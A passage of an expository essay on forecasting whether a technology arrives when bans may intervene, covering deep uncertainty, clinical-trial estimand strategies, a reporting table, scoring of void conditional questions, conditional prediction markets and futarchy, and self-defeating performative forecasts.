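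Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, argue against consensus probabilities in more detail. They describe climate policy as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right models, probabilities or values. Experts' probabilities may then be inaccurate, and decision-makers will tend to believe whichever ones suit their politics. Lempert and colleagues recommend starting from a plan, finding the futures in which it fails, and asking how likely those futures would have to be to justify a different plan.

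This method works for bans too. Suppose a hospital can spend $2 million preparing for a new treatment, and the preparation is worth $5 million if the treatment arrives and nothing if it doesn't. The spending is worthwhile if the treatment has more than a 40% chance of arriving. If the technical chance is 60% and bans are independent of technical progress, the managers should go ahead unless they think a ban is more than one-third likely. They don't need to agree whether the chance of a ban is 10% or 25%. But if their estimates range from 20% to 50%, they still have to debate the probability, because some estimates favor spending the money and others don't.

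In a technology forecast, a rough probability of a ban, labelled as rough, seems better than none, because readers who see no figure for interruptions are likely to treat the chance as zero.

### How clinical trials count interruptions

Patients in a clinical trial may stop taking the treatment, start taking another drug, or die. Statisticians call these "intercurrent events", and researchers can reach different results depending on how they count them. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), an international guideline, tells researchers to decide before the trial which effect they want to measure and how they will treat each kind of event. This makes it harder to exclude patients whose data are unfavorable after seeing the results.

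The guideline describes five strategies, each with a rough counterpart in technology forecasting. The table applies them to the earlier example of two equally likely worlds, in which a ban is more likely when progress is fast.

| Strategy | What researchers measure | Technology forecast | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The outcome, whether or not the event occurs | Unconditional | 36% |
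| Hypothetical | The outcome in an imagined case where the event does not occur | Bans made impossible | 60% |
| Composite | The outcome, with the event counted as a failure | Arrival with no ban | 36% |
| While on treatment | The outcome up to the time of the event | Arrival before any ban | 36% |
| Principal stratum | The outcome among patients who would not have the event | Futures in which no ban happens | 51% |

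Three of the figures are the same only because a ban in this example always prevents arrival. If a technology could still arrive after an interruption, that arrival would count as a success in a treatment policy forecast and as a failure in a composite forecast. In the first worked example, where an interrupted technology kept a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, the treatment policy forecast would be 42% and the composite forecast would be 40%.

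The guideline warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous. It could mean that the medication is unavailable, or that the patient doesn't need it. Patients who don't need extra medication are probably doing better than the rest, so the two readings give different results. "If there is no ban" is ambiguous in the same way and could refer to either the 60% or the 51%.

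Some hypothetical conditions also make poor questions. According to the guideline, the effect of a treatment "if all subjects had been able to continue" is not well defined unless researchers discuss why the subjects would have continued. A forecast that assumes governments will ignore an alarming technology needs a similar explanation of why they would.

The guideline recommends reporting some results with a second number. For example, a result for patients who would not have the event should come with the proportion of patients in that group. By the same rule, a forecaster who publishes the 51% should also publish the 70% chance that no ban happens.

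EIWG (2025), a working group on applying the guideline, reports no consensus on whether to choose events by their likely frequency or their clinical importance. It also reports the view that only the treatment policy strategy can cover unlisted events. An unconditional forecast has the same advantage because it can allow for interruptions the forecaster has not thought of.

A disclosure rule also does not ensure that people choose a useful condition. Fleming (2025) regrets that the guideline has led many researchers to propose hypothetical, while-on-treatment or principal stratum strategies for their trials' main results. These strategies use what happened to patients after random assignment. Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable, and researchers can lose that comparability if they select patients or measurements based on later events.

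### A reporting format

Forecasters can borrow the dated condition from budget projections and the second number from clinical trials. A report on the example with two worlds might look like this, with 2040 as the forecast date:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The technology works by the end of 2040 |
| Exact condition | No government is able to ban the work; other laws as of December 2026 |
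| Chance under that condition | 60% |
| Chance given that no ban happens | 51% |
| Chance of a ban by 2040 | 30% (50% if progress is fast, 10% if slow) |
| Chance of a catastrophe by 2040 | Not estimated; treated as zero |
| Unconditional chance by 2040 | 36% |
| Chance of arrival after 2040 or never | 64% (30% banned, 34% unfinished) |
| Median if bans were impossible | Before the end of 2040 |
| Median with bans included | After 2040, if there is one |

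The separate figures for fast and slow progress stop readers from multiplying 60% by 70% and getting 42%. The line on catastrophes matters even without an estimate, because readers learn from it that they can add their own.

The 64% includes futures where the work is unfinished, in which engineers may succeed in 2041, and futures where the technology is banned. If bans are permanent, the technology will never arrive in the second group, so the chance that it ever arrives is at most 70%. A forecast covering a long period should give the unconditional chance for several dates, because the chance for a single date doesn't show how much of the remaining probability is delay.

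Few news stories have room for a table, so the forecaster should also provide one sentence to quote, such as "We put the chance at 36% by 2040, or 60% if nobody could ban it." The unconditional number should come first, so that readers still get the forecaster's actual estimate if a journalist quotes only the first half. When a group leads with a conditional number, as the AI Futures Project now does, readers may mistake it for the unconditional estimate if someone repeats it without the condition.

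### What happens to the score when a question is void

The Brier score is a common way to test probability forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A 60% forecast therefore has a penalty of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports f, the penalty they should expect is:

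p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when f equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if an honest forecast gets the best expected score, as it does here.

On forecasting sites, a conditional question usually becomes void if its condition fails. In the example with two worlds, a ban would void 30% of such questions, and the forecaster would not be scored on them. The technology would arrive in 51% of the remaining cases. An engineer who always said 60%, and was exactly right about the engineering, would look overconfident by nine points. To get the best score, she would have to report 51%, which is the chance of arrival in cases where no ban happens, rather than the chance if bans were ruled out.

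A vague condition makes the test even weaker. Out of 100 such technologies, 36 arrive, 30 are banned and 34 remain unfinished. Suppose the forecaster persuades the judges that half of the unfinished technologies suffered a "major disruption" and should also be void. The success rate rises from 36 out of 70 (51%) to 36 out of 53 (68%), and a forecast that was too high now looks too low. The question should therefore state in advance what counts as an interruption and who decides.

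A better solution is to ask about the condition as well. The forecaster gives probabilities for three outcomes: arrival without a ban (36%), a ban (30%) and neither (34%). One of them has to happen, so a ban can't make the question void. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the technology arrives, it works out as follows:

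ln 0.70 + ln 0.514 = ln 0.36

The first term scores the forecast that there would be no ban, and the second scores the forecast that the technology would then arrive. Their sum is the score for predicting both at once. If a ban happens, the forecaster gets ln 0.30 instead of going unscored. This scoring still does not test the 60%, because nobody can observe a world in which bans are impossible.

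Unconditional questions are simpler, because a ban that stops the technology settles the question as "no". The engineer's forecast should have included the chance of a ban, even if the engineer feels unlucky.

Forecasts of human extinction are an exception, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If anyone is alive to check, the first gets a Brier penalty of 0.01 and the second 0.0001. The lower forecast scores better whether or not it was more reasonable, so a forecaster who cared only about their record would give extinction a 0% chance.

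Some researchers have proposed markets that pay traders without checking the outcome, for example by comparing their forecasts with those of other traders. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets can reward honesty only if traders have a "common prior", meaning that they would agree if they had the same information. That is a strong assumption for forecasts of extinction, since people who have read the same arguments still give very different probabilities.

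### Forecasts for policies that nobody chooses

A government considering a ban might ask for two forecasts, one with the ban and one without, but it will learn how only one of them turned out. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) points out that decision-makers cannot tell whether they missed important information about the actions they didn't take.

A dishonest expert who opposes the ban can predict that it would be disastrous, and if the government believes her and doesn't impose it, nobody can test the prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that, with a single expert, no scoring rule solves this problem if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Later researchers showed that the expert has a reason to be honest if the decision-maker chooses partly at random and gives every option some chance. But few parliaments would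 let a lottery decide whether to permit a technology they thought catastrophic. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes having several experts compete, although competition can't expose a mistake they all share.

### Why conditional market prices can mislead

In a conditional prediction market, traders might pay 51 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a technology arrives by 2040. If a ban happens, the market cancels the trades and refunds the traders. Some economists, most prominently Robin Hanson, have proposed using such markets to choose policies.

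Like the vitamin D contracts described earlier, these prices may not show cause and effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an invented example in which the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is one in three if Hillary Clinton wins an election and one in four if Jeb Bush wins. Voters still have no reason to prefer either candidate, because the election result reflects the danger but does not change it.

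Bans can produce the same illusion. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and the government has secret evidence about which it is. In the invented figures below, a ban halves the risk of disaster in both cases.

| | Dangerous | Fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government bans it | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of disaster without a ban | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of disaster with a ban | 10% | 1% |

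Well-informed traders would price a disaster at about 9 cents with a ban and 4 cents without one. Anyone who took the difference to be the ban's effect would conclude that a ban more than doubles the risk. According to *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Hanson himself warned in 2013 that prices can be seriously distorted when decision-makers know things that traders do not.

The government could remove this clue by promising to do whatever the market recommends, but another problem would remain. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes a market in two coins. The coin with the higher price gets tossed, contracts on it pay $1 if it lands heads, and traders in the other coin get their money back. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails.

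A trader should prefer tossing A but may pay more for a contract on B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, the contract's price will rise and it will pay out. If they discover that B always lands tails, the price will fall and the trader will get a refund. The refund removes most of the downside, so the contract on the worse coin can have the higher price.

Hanson replied that prices will settle on the most profitable conditional estimate, and that decision-makers should use the same one. He did not say that this estimate would equal the effect of the decision. In the secret evidence example, a government that followed his advice would reject a ban that halves the risk.

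One commenter on the essay thought the distortion mattered mainly for unlikely conditions. Suppose a market covers several cancer treatments, one of which is cutting off the patient's left leg, and there is a 1% chance that test results will show this to be the best option. Traders can safely bid up its price because they will almost certainly get their money back. Prices that are too high may also stay too high. A commenter on *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* observed that a trader who thinks a price of 10% should be 5% has little reason to bet if the question will probably be void. Markets conditional on an unlikely AI treaty have both problems.

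The prices still have some value. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* recommends more conditional markets, but also recommends treating their prices sceptically when making decisions, as people should treat observational statistics.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can change the events it predicts. For example, a government that reads that a dangerous technology has a 60% chance of being developed may ban it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of influence made reliable economic forecasting impossible.

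Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954, as did Herbert Simon independently. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain their argument in *Performative Prediction* (2023). A public forecast, unlike a private one, can affect events, so the outcome is some function R of the published forecast. A public forecast f is correct if f = R(f). On a graph with both the forecast and the outcome running from 0 to 1, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. At least one correct forecast therefore exists, provided that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump.

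Suppose engineers have a 60% chance of success without a ban, and the chance of a ban equals the published forecast, f. The chance that the technology arrives is then R(f) = 0.6 × (1 − f). If forecasters publish 60%, the chance of arrival falls to 24%. If they publish 24%, the government is less likely to impose a ban, and the chance of arrival is about 46%. Only a forecast of 37.5% remains correct after publication.

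The proof fails if governments react suddenly. If they impose a ban whenever the published forecast is above 50%, and otherwise do nothing, no correct forecast exists. A forecast above 50% leads to a ban, which makes the true chance zero, while a forecast of 50% or lower leaves it at 60%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use Covid-19 as an example of this "prophet's dilemma". A forecast of many infections leads to social distancing, which prevents them.

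Their solution is to make the forecast conditional on the response. "60% without a ban, 0% with one" stays correct whatever the government does after reading it. This is a strong argument for publishing the conditional number, but only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the ban. A confident forecast might also attract investment and speed up the engineering, which would raise the chance of success without a ban. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models such cases by letting the true chance move part of the way towards the published one. If it moved a fifth of the way, publishing 90% would raise a true 60% to 66%.

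Proper scoring rules can also reward an incorrect forecast. In the example where 37.5% is correct, a forecaster gets the lowest expected Brier penalty by publishing 41%. The extra alarm makes a ban more likely and lowers the chance of arrival to 35%, which makes the outcome slightly easier to predict. The forecaster gains very little in this example, but Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts when forecasts influence outcomes.

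Even when a correct public forecast exists, forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters would have to know how everyone will respond, including how much people will believe them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can learn to make accurate forecasts of this kind by publishing many of them and observing the results. That could work for predictions about thousands of patients or students, but a particular technology arrives only once. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can match the outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation between cases.

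A warning that does not come true may still have been a good one. President Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons did not come true, partly because governments worked to prevent that spread, although many states might have gone without the weapons anyway.

This defence is easy to abuse. Suppose we think a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. If they are reliable, the disaster they predict has an 80% chance of happening if nobody acts. If they are an alarmist, it has a 20% chance. If nobody acts and no disaster happens, the chance that they are reliable falls from 50% to 20%. If a ban that was certain to work comes first, the chance stays at 50%. The ban excuses the miss, but it doesn't show that the warning was right. If the ban had only a 25% chance of working and no disaster happens, the chance that they are reliable falls to 32%.

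These sums assume that the government would have been equally likely to act on either forecaster's warning. If it had good evidence of its own, the ban counts a little in the forecaster's favour.

Forecasters who want to be able to defend a failed forecast by saying that people acted to prevent the outcome should publish the conditional forecast before anyone acts, and say what sort of action would make it void. They should also predict something that can still be checked if prevention happens, such as what will happen in countries that ignore the warning. The people who forecast far too much nuclear power for 2000 could not have used this defence, because utilities did not cancel reactors in response to alarming forecasts.
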